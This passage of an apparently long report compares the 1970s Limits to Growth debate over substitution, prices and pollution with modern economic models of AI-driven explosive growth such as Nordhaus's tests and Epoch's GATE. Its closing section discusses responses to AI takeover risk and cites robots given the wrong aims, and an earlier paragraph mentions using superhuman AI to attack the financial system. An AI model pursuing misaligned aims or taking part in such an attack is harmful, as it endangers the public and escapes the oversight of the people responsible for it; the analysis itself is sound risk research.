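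Georgescu-Roegen's former student Herman Daly took up his argument. Daly (1974), in *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania*, had already attacked orthodox ideas of growth and scarcity at the height of the World3 dispute. He later compared the economists' production function to a recipe in which the cook gets a bigger cake by stirring faster in a bigger bowl. In 1997 Daly edited a special issue of the journal *Ecological Economics* on Georgescu-Roegen's work. Costanza (1997), in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, explains that Daly's own paper was almost a direct challenge to Solow and Stiglitz, so the journal gave them the chance to respond to this long-standing criticism.

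Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that nobody takes the infinite future in such models seriously. Economists write them to find out whether growth can continue for the next 50 or 60 years, and over that period capital can replace resources even though capital is made of resources. More precise machines waste less material. A drinks can contained far less aluminium than it had a few years earlier, and a light calculator did work that had once taken pounds of machinery. He also pointed out that economists measure output by the value of the services it provides, which need not rise and fall with the weight of the output.

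Over 60 years, the calculation above requires people to use about a fifth of the original resources with 2.2 times the capital, which is demanding but far less so than 1/441. The shorter horizon is a good defence of the models, but it poorly answers the question that *The Limits to Growth* had raised. Sixty years from 1972 ends in 2032, while in the baseline run of *Beyond the Limits*, as Nordhaus describes it, population grows until about 2035 and then falls by more than half by 2100. Georgescu-Roegen was thinking about the whole future of the species, so in his view Stiglitz had answered a different question.

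### Looking for the elasticity in the record

Stiglitz wrote in 1979 that no simulation would ever reveal the value of the elasticity of substitution. Once economists know the value, they can use algebra to work out whether an economy can last. A simulation can then help show whether trouble is 50 or 500 years away. If he was right, the hundreds of runs of World2 and World3 could not have settled the debate over substitution, whoever did them.

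Stiglitz proposed looking at shares of income instead. If the elasticity of substitution were well below one, owners of a resource that became scarce should have received a growing share of national income. Land had become much scarcer relative to people, yet its share had fallen from as much as half, in earlier centuries, to far less. This could mean that substituting for land is fairly easy, or that farmers' inventions have made each hectare more productive. The two explanations lead to different forecasts if invention slows down, and Stiglitz suspected that the data were too imprecise to settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists.

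The long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution when very little of the resource is left, but all the data come from times when it was plentiful. Manufacturers may find the first savings easy and the last ones impossible, or they may switch to a different technology once prices force them to. Georgescu-Roegen compared the economists' position to watching one person until the age of thirty and concluding that he will never develop hardened arteries. He thought any data from the past century's "mineralogical bonanza" were bound to support a forecast of continued growth.

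Stiglitz and Georgescu-Roegen also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Stiglitz wanted the pessimists to show that substitution is difficult in every industry, that consumers will not change their habits and that useful inventions are unlikely. Georgescu-Roegen replied that the optimists had never proved that substitution is easy. Stiglitz's standard is very high, since difficult substitution in a single industry that everyone depends on could be enough to cause a shortage. But the MIT team had announced a most probable outcome, and it lacked the evidence about substitution that such a definite forecast needs.

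Nordhaus tried to measure the effect of scarcity without estimating the elasticity for the whole economy. He compared a future in which resources stay abundant at today's prices with one in which they become scarcer, and added up the difference for each kind of resource. By his estimate, scarcity and pollution would slow world growth by 0.31 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2050. Energy accounted for half of this slowdown, and land, other minerals, local pollution and global warming for the rest. Income per head in rich countries would grow by 1.29 percent a year instead of 1.6.

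The close match with the 0.31 percent in his growth equation is mostly a coincidence, because the two calculations use different evidence. The sector figures are also uncertain. Nordhaus took the energy figure from his own model, chose the cost of warming as a compromise between rough estimates, and left out tropical deforestation and epidemics. But for average incomes to stop rising, technical progress would have to slow drastically or the drag would have to be about five times his estimate. That is reasonable evidence against a collapse by 2050 through the gradual depletion he measured. It provides little evidence about sudden damage or the decades after 2050.

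Two economists who commented on the paper agreed with most of it but had reservations. Robert Stavins thought that overshoot and collapse could realistically describe some living resources. A species may die out once its numbers fall below the minimum it needs to breed. The passenger pigeon died out this way, although hunters never shot every bird. Martin Weitzman found the forecast reasonable but would have given it a wider margin of error. He recalled that the classical economists had expected scarce land to end growth, and he saw no reason why a profession that had reversed itself so completely in a century could not do so again.

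Nordhaus concedes that collapse is possible and that only evidence can settle the dispute. This follows from his equations, in which the outcome depends on how much scarce land and resources slow growth, how population responds to income, and how far labour and capital can replace what runs short. If one of his lethal conditions held, even perfectly working markets could not prevent economic decline, because "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it".

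## Substitution, bottlenecks and investment in models of AI-driven growth

Economists now use similar equations to ask whether AI could make growth explode, usually meaning that world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year instead of about 3 percent. The answer again depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. Difficult substitution ends growth in World3, and in models of AI it keeps cheap computing from speeding growth up very much.

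### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked whether information technology would soon cause a sharp and lasting acceleration of growth. Information capital, meaning computers and software, keeps getting cheaper. If its elasticity of substitution with labour is above one, people buy so much more of it that its share of income grows, and the economy's growth rate moves closer to that of its fastest-growing input. If the elasticity is below one, information capital's share shrinks and it matters less and less to growth.

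In the invented economy below, labour is constant and information capital, which starts with a 5 percent share of income, grows continuously at 10 percent a year.

| Year | Share of income, elasticity 1.25 | Economic growth | Share of income, elasticity 0.8 | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 13% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 28% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
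| 150 | 51% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With an elasticity of 0.8, information capital produces total growth of 23 percent over all time. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about Nordhaus's paper, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus used an elasticity of 1.25 and let technology improve capital by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation stayed constant. Unlike in the invented economy, growth would not level off at 10 percent, because people also invest part of their extra output in more capital.

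Nordhaus then looked for signs that the real economy was on such a path. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on an online forum, summarises six tests:

| Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising slowly |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
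| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | It did, but slowly |
| Wages grow faster | Wage growth was slowing |

Four of the six went the wrong way, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

The productivity slowdown has since ended. In 2026, output per hour in American businesses has been growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since the 1940s.

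The tests would give warning of a gradual acceleration like the one in the first table. They are less useful if AI learns to do a large new group of jobs within a few years, because the elasticity would then change. For example, software would go from being a poor substitute for an accountant, as a spreadsheet is, to a very good one if it could do everything an accountant does.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

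Even perfect substitution in one task may not raise total output much. Suppose a company writes reports, and each takes an hour of analysis and an hour of checking. Somebody who works eight hours a day can finish four. If AI makes the analysis free and instant, the same person can check reports all day and finish eight, but further improvements to the analysis would not raise that number. If the company instead had separate analysts who could not do the checking, AI would save their wages but the company would produce no more reports.

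Economists call the remaining task a bottleneck or a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites an example from Charles Jones of Stanford: the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a faulty seal. Jones also notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

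Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model around this idea. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms switch to machines once they are cheaper. Between tasks, the elasticity is only 0.3. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

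where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only 0.9 percent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti give 18).

That figure is so low partly because the formula leaves displaced workers idle, whereas many would presumably change jobs over several decades. Suppose cognitive work, other work and capital each earn a third of income. If all the cognitive workers moved to the other jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48 percent, which is two and a half times the earlier figure but still far from an explosion.

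Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low elasticity is the share of income that computers earn. It rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one would produce this pattern, as the right-hand columns of the first table show. Nordhaus had found that information capital was becoming more important, but he measured its share of the capital stock, not of all income. The income figures predate most of the recent boom in data centres.

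Jones and Tonetti's history of automation has weaker support. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of later productivity growth in American private business would have disappeared. The estimate depends on the share of tasks machines were doing in each decade. No such data existed, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge when each was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their baseline, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. Nordhaus's complaint about measurement applies here, though Jones and Tonetti themselves published the check that reveals the problem.

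Jones and Tonetti also used the model to forecast growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Both forecasts assume a low elasticity of substitution, so the difference comes from how fast the remaining tasks are automated. They also consider a future in which machines never learn to do the last 5 percent of tasks, such as calming a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten. Growth would then eventually depend on how quickly people get better at those tasks.

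### Replies from people who expect faster automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks most of the disagreement is about how serious these bottlenecks are. Economists expect some tasks to remain difficult for a long time, while many AI researchers expect machines to do all of them. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for. The fastest scenario discussed in the post has growth of 13 percent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because of this earlier automation.

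The disagreement is about when full automation will arrive, which the elasticity of substitution does not determine. A bottleneck limits growth only while people still have to do the task, so anyone who believes a compute-anchored forecast of full automation in the 2030s has little reason to worry about bottlenecks in the 2050s. The economists' argument is more useful for the years before full automation. It implies that AI could do most tasks very well while growth remained fairly ordinary, so ordinary growth would not prove that AI had stopped advancing.

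Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring forward its dangers. Large gains require machines that can do nearly everything, but someone who wants to cause harm only has to break one link, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence that the risk of misuse is low.

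### When AI does the research

A more ambitious reply is that AI will speed up research, including research on removing the bottlenecks. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it takes more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

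*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's description of its model of AI and the world economy, uses a version of this law:

growth of efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the efficiency already reached, I is the amount of research, and θ sets the overall scale. A larger φ means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra research helps more. For software, Epoch uses a φ of 0.32 and a λ of 0.14 when it measures research in dollars. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, companies would have to spend about 190 times as much on research to keep progress at the same rate.

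λ is about 0.4 when research input is measured in researchers instead of dollars. If AI systems do all the research, and software ten times as efficient lets the same computers run ten times as many of them, the growth rate is proportional to S^(0.4 − 0.32). Each tenfold gain in efficiency then makes progress 20 percent faster, and it keeps accelerating. If λ were 0.3, progress would slow down slightly instead. As with the elasticity of substitution, a small change in a badly measured number determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Epoch took the 0.4 mainly from the development of Stockfish, a chess program, because the data were much better than for anything else.

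Research also has weak links. Jones notes that computers invert matrices quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Experiments on AI also need computing power, so ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same computers might not produce ten times as much useful research. GATE leaves out the possibility that AI automates research in general, which makes its forecasts more cautious.

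### What GATE assumes

GATE is an integrated assessment model like Nordhaus's DICE, with AI in place of the climate. Each year, the economy invests in chips, in research on hardware and software, and in ordinary capital such as factories. The investment increases effective compute. Some of that compute trains AI systems that can do more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers", Epoch's term for enough AI to replace one person at a task. This raises output, so the economy can invest more the next year.

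The parameters range from public statistics to guesses:

| Parameter | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World output and workforce | $110 trillion, 3.6 billion people | World Bank figures |
| Cost of expanding ordinary capital quickly | 1 year | Studies of past investment, with estimates from 0.1 to 10 |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | Midpoint of estimates for capital and labour |
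| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Most that software efficiency can improve | 10,000-fold | Three rough arguments; "highly speculative" |
| How steeply costs rise when chip production expands | Exponent of 4 | An assumption about supply chains |

Epoch gives a reason for every number and lets users change nearly all of them, but acknowledges "very limited empirical evidence" for many of the most important ones. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as work still to do. The figure for full automation is also older than the rest of the model. Crox had already argued for a requirement thousands of times smaller, which would make full automation arrive sooner.

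The elasticity of 0.61 is twice Jones and Tonetti's. Both derive it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, but they use those studies differently. When machines get cheaper, firms also hand over whole tasks to them, so capital and labour look more interchangeable in the data than the tasks themselves are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit, while Epoch uses the middle of the range. Jones and Tonetti's reasoning seems better here, and it suggests that GATE's central value is too high. Putting both models' values into Jones and Tonetti's formula shows how much this matters:

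| Elasticity between tasks | Extra output if machines do a third of the economy's work infinitely well |
|---|---|
| 0.17 (GATE's lowest setting) | 8% |
| 0.30 (Jones and Tonetti) | 19% |
| 0.61 (GATE's central value) | 87% |
| 0.83 (GATE's highest setting) | 660% |

GATE combines tasks with capital differently, so these are not its forecasts. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch, also doubted that a single fixed number could describe how people and AI work together. An AI that now does routine work for an expert might later supervise or replace the expert. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if the number changed over time or differed across the economy.

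### Results and what they depend on

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with their model's central values, the world economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model gives 23 percent growth for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The productivity figures for 2026 are consistent with their judgment.

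The modelers tried to slow growth in the model, but even a much lower elasticity of substitution usually failed to prevent a large acceleration. They then made investors uncertain about how much AI could automate, let companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and stopped displaced workers from changing jobs. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around the time of full automation. They were reluctant to add more obstacles because at some point they would be forcing the model to produce a result they wanted.

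GATE assumes that every task becomes automatable once there is enough effective compute, which favours explosive growth. A low elasticity of substitution makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck, but only until those tasks are automated too. Lowering the elasticity can therefore delay the explosion but cannot remove its cause. A more demanding test would leave 5 percent of tasks permanently to people, as Jones and Tonetti do. Even with Epoch's option for uncertain investors, full automation still happens in the model, and the investors only doubt that it will.

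Natural resources, the main concern of the 1970s, have no effect on output at GATE's standard settings. Users can give them an exponent of up to 0.3. With an exponent of 0.2, Nordhaus's combined figure for land and resources, a 30 percent increase in capital and labour would raise output by 23 percent instead of 30. The gap would compound, since lower output leaves less to invest.

Another omission has the opposite effect, making GATE's growth too slow if the rest of the model is right. GATE has no technical progress outside computing, so AI never discovers a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Epoch explains that including such progress often makes growth infinite, which its method of solving the model cannot handle.

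### How investment responds

Critics could say that in the simplest compute-anchored models, spending follows a trend whatever happens in the economy. Davidson's model let investment rise as AI improved. GATE goes further and calculates how much it would be worth investing each year. Its imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give people the most benefit over many decades. At the standard settings, the planner also knows in advance how much compute each task will need.

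The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce at least that much. If an extra $20 trillion of investment brought full automation forward by one year, it could pay for itself. The model's planner therefore invests heavily long before AI earns much. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), gives nearly $20 trillion and calls the figure unrealistic.

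Actual spending was far lower, but it has grown quickly. Epoch estimated that the major AI companies invested about $200 billion in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a total of roughly $700 billion in capital spending for 2026. Some of that is unrelated to AI, and the total leaves out other companies' AI spending. The $700 billion is still about a thirtieth of GATE's recommended investment for 2025.

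Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. Assuming that companies capture only a fraction of the benefits barely changes the recommended figure for 2025, and adding uncertainty about automation reduces it from 24 to 15 percent of world output. They take the remaining difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit that investors may have noticed something the model gets wrong. The possibility that the model is wrong deserves more weight than they give it. The model fails the only test for which data already exist, since it misses current investment by a factor of thirty, and its growth forecasts depend on that investment.

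GATE therefore only partly addresses the criticism that compute-anchored models omit economic feedback. Investment responds to expected returns, and expanding chip production rapidly becomes expensive. But the model has no wages, interest rates or other prices, and no competing companies. Golub points out that under ideal conditions a market would make the same choices as the planner, except that companies ignore some of the benefits and harms of research. He includes dangers from AI among those harms, so it is unclear whether companies do too little research or too much. People in World3 never look ahead, while GATE's planner normally sees the whole path to full automation. Real investors have some foresight, but they can still build too much or cut investment out of fear.

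Economists in the 1970s mostly described feedback that would avert a shortage, in which a scarce material becomes expensive and people use less of it. Economic feedback can also bring advanced AI sooner, because high returns to AI attract money that pays for more chips and research. Someone who forecast AI in 2024 by assuming that spending would stay at $200 billion would have left out economic feedback, as World3 did, and would probably have predicted too late a date for advanced AI.

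## Prices and adaptation in the World3 debate

Robert Solow gave the best-known account of how rising prices could avert a shortage. In *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973), he complained that nothing in the models of Forrester and the Meadows team becomes more expensive as it runs out. He called the models "bad science and therefore bad guides to public policy".

### Solow's argument

The main argument of the article has six steps:

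1. The world has finite stocks of natural resources and a finite capacity to absorb waste.
2. The economy in the models uses up both at an increasing rate.
3. Nothing in the models makes people cut their use gradually and in advance as exhaustion approaches.
4. Any system with these rules will hit its ceiling and collapse, and nobody needs a computer to work that out.
5. In a real economy, a resource that is running out becomes more expensive, so people use less of it and look for alternatives.
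6. The sudden collapse in the models therefore follows from leaving prices out.

If the argument is right, the MIT team had not given a good reason to expect a collapse, though prices might still fail to prevent one. Solow said he was not arguing for any particular alternative or defending laissez-faire. He wrote that private buyers and sellers may neglect future generations, and that their responses may be slow, uncoordinated or based on bad information.

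Carl Kaysen, an economist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 1972. In an interview that Oltmans (1975) published in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he described the MIT model as a set of quantities growing towards a fixed ceiling. If technology also improves exponentially, the ceiling rises, and the outcome depends on what links the ceiling to demand. Kaysen thought prices were the link, because scarcity makes a resource more expensive, and the higher price both reduces demand and pays for new technology.

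As evidence, Kaysen pointed out that minerals and farm products had made up a shrinking share of American output, whereas growing scarcity should have raised that share. But World3's standard run had used very little of its resources by 1970, so the model did not imply serious scarcity by then either.

### More output from each tonne

Solow also argued that people had been getting steadily more out of natural resources. Angry Bear's *Is the Ecological Salvation of the Human Species at Hand?*, a blog post critical of Solow, gives his figures for the United States from 1950 to 1970. The country's output roughly doubled, while its use of iron grew by 20 percent, manganese by 30 percent, and copper, lead and zinc by about a third. Output per tonne rose by 3 percent a year for soft coal, about 2.5 percent for iron, and about 2 percent for copper, lead and zinc. Oil was the main exception, since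 output per barrel was about the same in 1970 as in 1951. Solow expected that to change as oil ran out.

These figures are weaker evidence for the price argument than they seem. Solow told a congressional subcommittee in December 1973 that exhaustible resources had generally not become more expensive, because progress had made mining, processing and transport cheaper (Joint Economic Committee, *Resource Scarcity, Economic Growth, and the Environment*, 1974). If so, rising prices do not explain why manufacturers learned to use copper more sparingly. The figures show technical progress, but nobody had yet seen how people would respond to serious depletion.

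Total use also kept growing. If copper use rises by a third every 20 years, a supply that would last 400 years at today's rate lasts about 133 years. If use grew as fast as output, the supply would last 78 years. Using less copper per unit of output therefore delays exhaustion by 55 years, which is a long time, but doesn't prevent it.

The Old Canard's *Denial, Then and Now* (2015) adds an objection from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1865 that more economical use of coal leads people to burn more of it. Jevons was describing efficiency that makes a service cheaper. But if the price of petrol doubles and new cars go twice as far on a litre, a kilometre costs the same as before, so drivers have no reason to drive further and petrol use falls by half. Jevons's objection is therefore stronger against Solow's figures for 1950 to 1970 than against the claim that higher prices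 reduce use.

### Following copper through the loop

Suppose the best copper mines begin to run down. According to Solow and Wilfred Beckerman, a British economist whose book The New York Review of Books discussed in 1975, the following should happen:

1. Mining companies turn to poorer ore, which costs more to dig up and refine, and the price of copper rises.
2. Goods that contain a lot of copper become more expensive, and people buy fewer of them.
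3. Dealers collect more scrap, because it is now worth more.
4. Companies explore remote places and open mines that would previously have lost money.
5. Manufacturers switch to cheaper materials, and engineers look for ways to do without copper.
6. Demand falls and supply grows until the price stops rising.

Beckerman thought glass fibres would probably replace copper in telephone lines, and they largely have. A World Bank task force thought that within 20 years companies could collect 100 million tonnes of metal-rich nodules from the seabed each year, raising copper production by about a quarter, but nobody was doing so commercially in 1992. An aluminium executive told Kaysen that their company planned to replace bauxite, the usual ore, with a more plentiful one at slightly greater cost, but the industry still relies almost entirely on bauxite. These two failures count only a little against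 the price argument, because copper and bauxite never became scarce enough to make the alternatives profitable.

Solow's argument requires people to cut back before a shortage arrives, so somebody must expect it. He told Congress that leaving oil in the ground is an investment like any other. If an owner expects the price to rise from $10 to $30 a barrel in 20 years, the expected return is 5.6 percent a year. If bonds pay 4 percent, the owner does better to wait. When many owners wait, less oil is for sale now, so the price rises and people economise decades before the wells run dry.

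Solow acknowledged that many resources have no market for delivery in the distant future, and that even experts cannot see far ahead. The few large producers might also spend their time trying to outguess one another. Copper cost about $2,000 a tonne in December 1973, more than $3,000 in April 1974 and about $1,500 in December 1974, although the world's copper deposits had hardly changed. The New York Review of Books attributed the swings partly to speculators and doubted that a mining company could work out from such prices whether to invest in low-grade ore.

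### Delays and overshoot

Every step in the loop takes time. Ridker told Congress that old cars have to wear out before people replace them, and that commuters need time to change their homes and jobs. James Boyd, who had directed a national commission on materials, said higher prices were already encouraging oil drilling. But the drillers were short of steel pipe, and steelmakers needed energy to make it.

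When supply falls, prices tend to overshoot at first. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose the supply of oil drops by 10 percent. If the elasticity is only 0.1 in the first year, the price has to rise to 2.9 times its old level before people use 10 percent less. If the elasticity reaches 0.5 after ten years, when people have bought smaller cars and insulated their houses, a price 23 percent above the old level is enough.

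Use itself can overshoot when the limit is on how much people can take or discharge each year, as with a fishery or a river that carries away waste. Suppose use grows at a yearly rate g, people start to respond only when it reaches the limit, and their response takes effect D years later. By then, use is

(1 + g)^D

times the limit.

| Delay | Overshoot at 2% growth | Overshoot at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
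| 5 years | 10% | 22% |
| 10 years | 22% | 48% |
| 20 years | 49% | 119% |
| 30 years | 81% | 224% |

The years people take to notice the shortage, agree on a response and build the alternative add up to a total delay of D years, so it makes no difference which step is slow. If they start D years early, there is no overshoot.

Dennis Meadows (1974), in *Tomorrow*, relied on delays of this kind. He argued that an economy will overshoot and collapse if it combines growth and limits with long delays, short planning horizons and resources that overuse can damage. A power plant or refinery took seven years to build. After 25 years of heavy investment, nuclear power supplied only a small fraction of America's energy. The country could mine more coal, but 41 percent of its coal miners were due to retire within ten years. As an example of short planning horizons, Meadows described a large electricity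 company's board meeting about a proposed gas-fired plant. When somebody warned that the gas would run out during the plant's lifetime, someone else replied, "I will be out of here before the natural gas runs out."

Meadows compared the world to a ship whose captains can see only a few feet ahead, and wanted the ship to slow down. Ridker had already called a similar picture "a rich man's image". He said passengers in comfortable cabins can wait for the fog to lift, but most of the world's people were poor and could not. He preferred to keep watch and deal with each danger directly. That is a good approach to dangers people can see in time, but the table shows how much it depends on quick responses.

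A high price can even make an overshoot worse. According to Reason's *Debunking Doomsday* (1978), the rising price of whale products led to so much innovation that the industry's output grew by 1,000 percent over 40 years, although there were fewer whales in 1860 than in 1820. Investors then turned to Pennsylvania's petroleum, which gave consumers a substitute, but until then the high price had paid for more hunting. No one owned the living whales, so no one could profit by leaving them in the sea. Solow likewise told Congress that the lack of ownership was to blame for the danger of extinction.

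### Responses already in World3

The MIT team's other defence was that World3 includes some responses to scarcity without calculating a price. For example, industry moves capital into mining as ore becomes poorer and into farming when food runs short. This is a reasonable way to simplify a model, because a price matters only if it changes what people do.

But these responses use up the capital that growth needs. The model leaves out responses that need less capital, such as making goods with less metal or, as Ridker pointed out, switching to another material. Adding a price to World3 would therefore change little unless the modellers also gave people other ways to respond when it rose.

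### Signals, substitutes and political will

Nordhaus thought that prices could signal absolute scarcity but not prevent it, and the invented economy used earlier to explain the elasticity of substitution shows why. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the resource to a hundredth of its original supply makes each unit 84 times as expensive, and its owners receive 92 percent of all income. Everyone can see the shortage and has a strong reason to end it, but output falls to 9 percent of its old level because nothing else can adequately replace the resource.

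People may also have good substitutes but no price signal to switch to them, as when a government holds a price down. Ridker said that American gas prices had been too low to encourage much exploration. Gordon MacDonald, a scientist who had served on the President's Council on Environmental Quality, estimated that an additional barrel of oil was worth about $20 to the country when newly found domestic oil sold for about $8.

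Governments hold prices down partly because high prices hurt people. Solow himself told Congress that it would be wrong to ration petrol by a simple price increase, because oil companies could not supply much more in the short run and most of the extra money would go to them as windfall profits. He preferred to encourage exploration directly, and said that if Congress did tax petrol and return the money to the public, it should look carefully at the effects on rich and poor. A price increase that could avert a shortage may therefore need political support to take effect.

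Forrester doubted that people should try to remove every physical limit. He argued that if engineers found enough energy and materials, growth would continue until crowding, crime or international conflict stopped it. Solow replied that Britain had plenty of social problems despite slow growth. Forrester had a point that solving one problem can worsen another, but he gave no comparable evidence that growth caused the social problems he listed.

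The Club of Rome itself soon placed more weight on politics. Presenting its second report, the Club's executives wrote that the real limits to growth were "social, political and managerial". Gordon (1976) reported that the Club's meeting that April appeared to reject the idea of insurmountable physical limits.

### Oil after 1973

The price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and early 1974, and more than doubled again in 1979 and 1980. People responded much as Solow had expected. World oil use fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983, as power companies switched to other fuels and drivers bought more efficient cars. In 1986 the price fell by about half. The United States now produces about three times as much economic output per barrel of oil as it did in 1973.

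Forecasts based on depletion did worse. Russell Peterson, chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, told Congress that oil production in the 48 contiguous states had peaked in 1970 and would fall by about half within 15 years, but it fell by about a quarter. Companies later learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 American output passed its 1970 record. Meadows had expected oil and gas to peak in importance by 2000, but American gas use was still growing in the early 2020s.

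The response was slow, however, and prices were not its only cause. More than a decade passed between the first jump in oil prices and their fall in 1986, with two severe recessions in between. Much of the new oil came from big fields in Alaska and the North Sea that had been discovered before 1973. Congress set fuel economy standards for cars in 1975, while price controls kept much domestic oil cheap for the rest of the decade. Some power companies replaced oil with coal, which emits more carbon dioxide for the same amount of energy.

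The exporting countries had also raised the price by political decision, not because they were running out of oil. Meadows replied that dwindling reserves had made the Arab action possible. He was partly right, since the United States would have been much harder to threaten if its own production had not peaked. But the price jumped within months. Oil after 1973 is good evidence that people adapt to an expensive resource, but it gives little support to the claim, which Solow's argument requires, that the price will rise gradually and long before exhaustion.

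### Pollution without a price

Solow conceded that the price system fails for pollution. Factories, power plants and drivers put their waste into the air and water without paying for the damage, so they pollute too much. Kaysen agreed that polluters had no financial reason to stop. The air's capacity to absorb waste can therefore run out while goods whose production pollutes it stay cheap.

Solow thought governments could correct this by limiting emissions or, preferably, by charging for them. A limit lets a factory emit a certain amount for free and forbids any more. A charge applies to every tonne, so it encourages manufacturers to change their methods and customers to buy cleaner goods. It also raises money for further cleaning. He cited an estimate that the United States had spent $8.5 billion on pollution control in 1970, or 1 percent of output, and could meet decent standards in 2000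 for about $50 billion, or 2 percent. Stopping growth would only hold pollution at its current level, whereas he wanted to cut some pollutants by half or more.

Solow called for a tax on sulphur emissions, among other measures. In 1990 Congress instead capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let companies trade permits, which also put a price on each tonne. Those emissions have since fallen by more than 90 percent while the economy has grown, although later regulations and cheap natural gas also contributed to the fall. This supports Solow's view that people can cut pollution while the economy grows, a response that the standard run of World3 leaves out.

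Spodek objects in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read* that some pollution violates people's liberty, so charging for it does not make the market free. Somebody must also notice the damage before anyone can charge for it. Meadows gave the example of DDT, which farmers began to use around 1940. The public learned of the harm about 20 years later, and the United States took another 10 to 12 years to agree on restrictions.

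Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, took even longer. Manufacturers had sold these gases since the 1930s for refrigerators and later for spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The damage did not raise the price of CFCs, because nobody owned the ozone layer or could charge for harming it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to restrict the gases, and rich countries had almost stopped making them by 1996.

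CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer will probably not return to its 1980 condition until about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The MIT team was right that such damage can continue long after people act, and that the market gives no warning of it. But governments agreed to act while the worst harm was still ahead, whereas no one in World3 acts that early unless the modellers add a policy. CFCs were also easier to control than many other pollutants, because a few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly everything people burn, and in most of the world people still pay nothing to emit it.

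## Protective responses in models of AI takeover

The price of using AI does not rise with the risk of a takeover, just as the price of CFCs did not include the damage they did to the ozone layer. Something other than price therefore has to make people respond. Customers may reject unreliable systems, courts and insurers may make developers pay for harm, researchers may correct known faults, and governments may regulate.

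### From the first fault to a response

Customers can reject a faulty product within days. Carlsmith points out that if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right aims, the likely result is that nobody buys the robots, not that the robots kill large numbers of cats. But customers only respond to faults that they notice and that affect them, so they may keep using a system that works well for them and harms somebody else.

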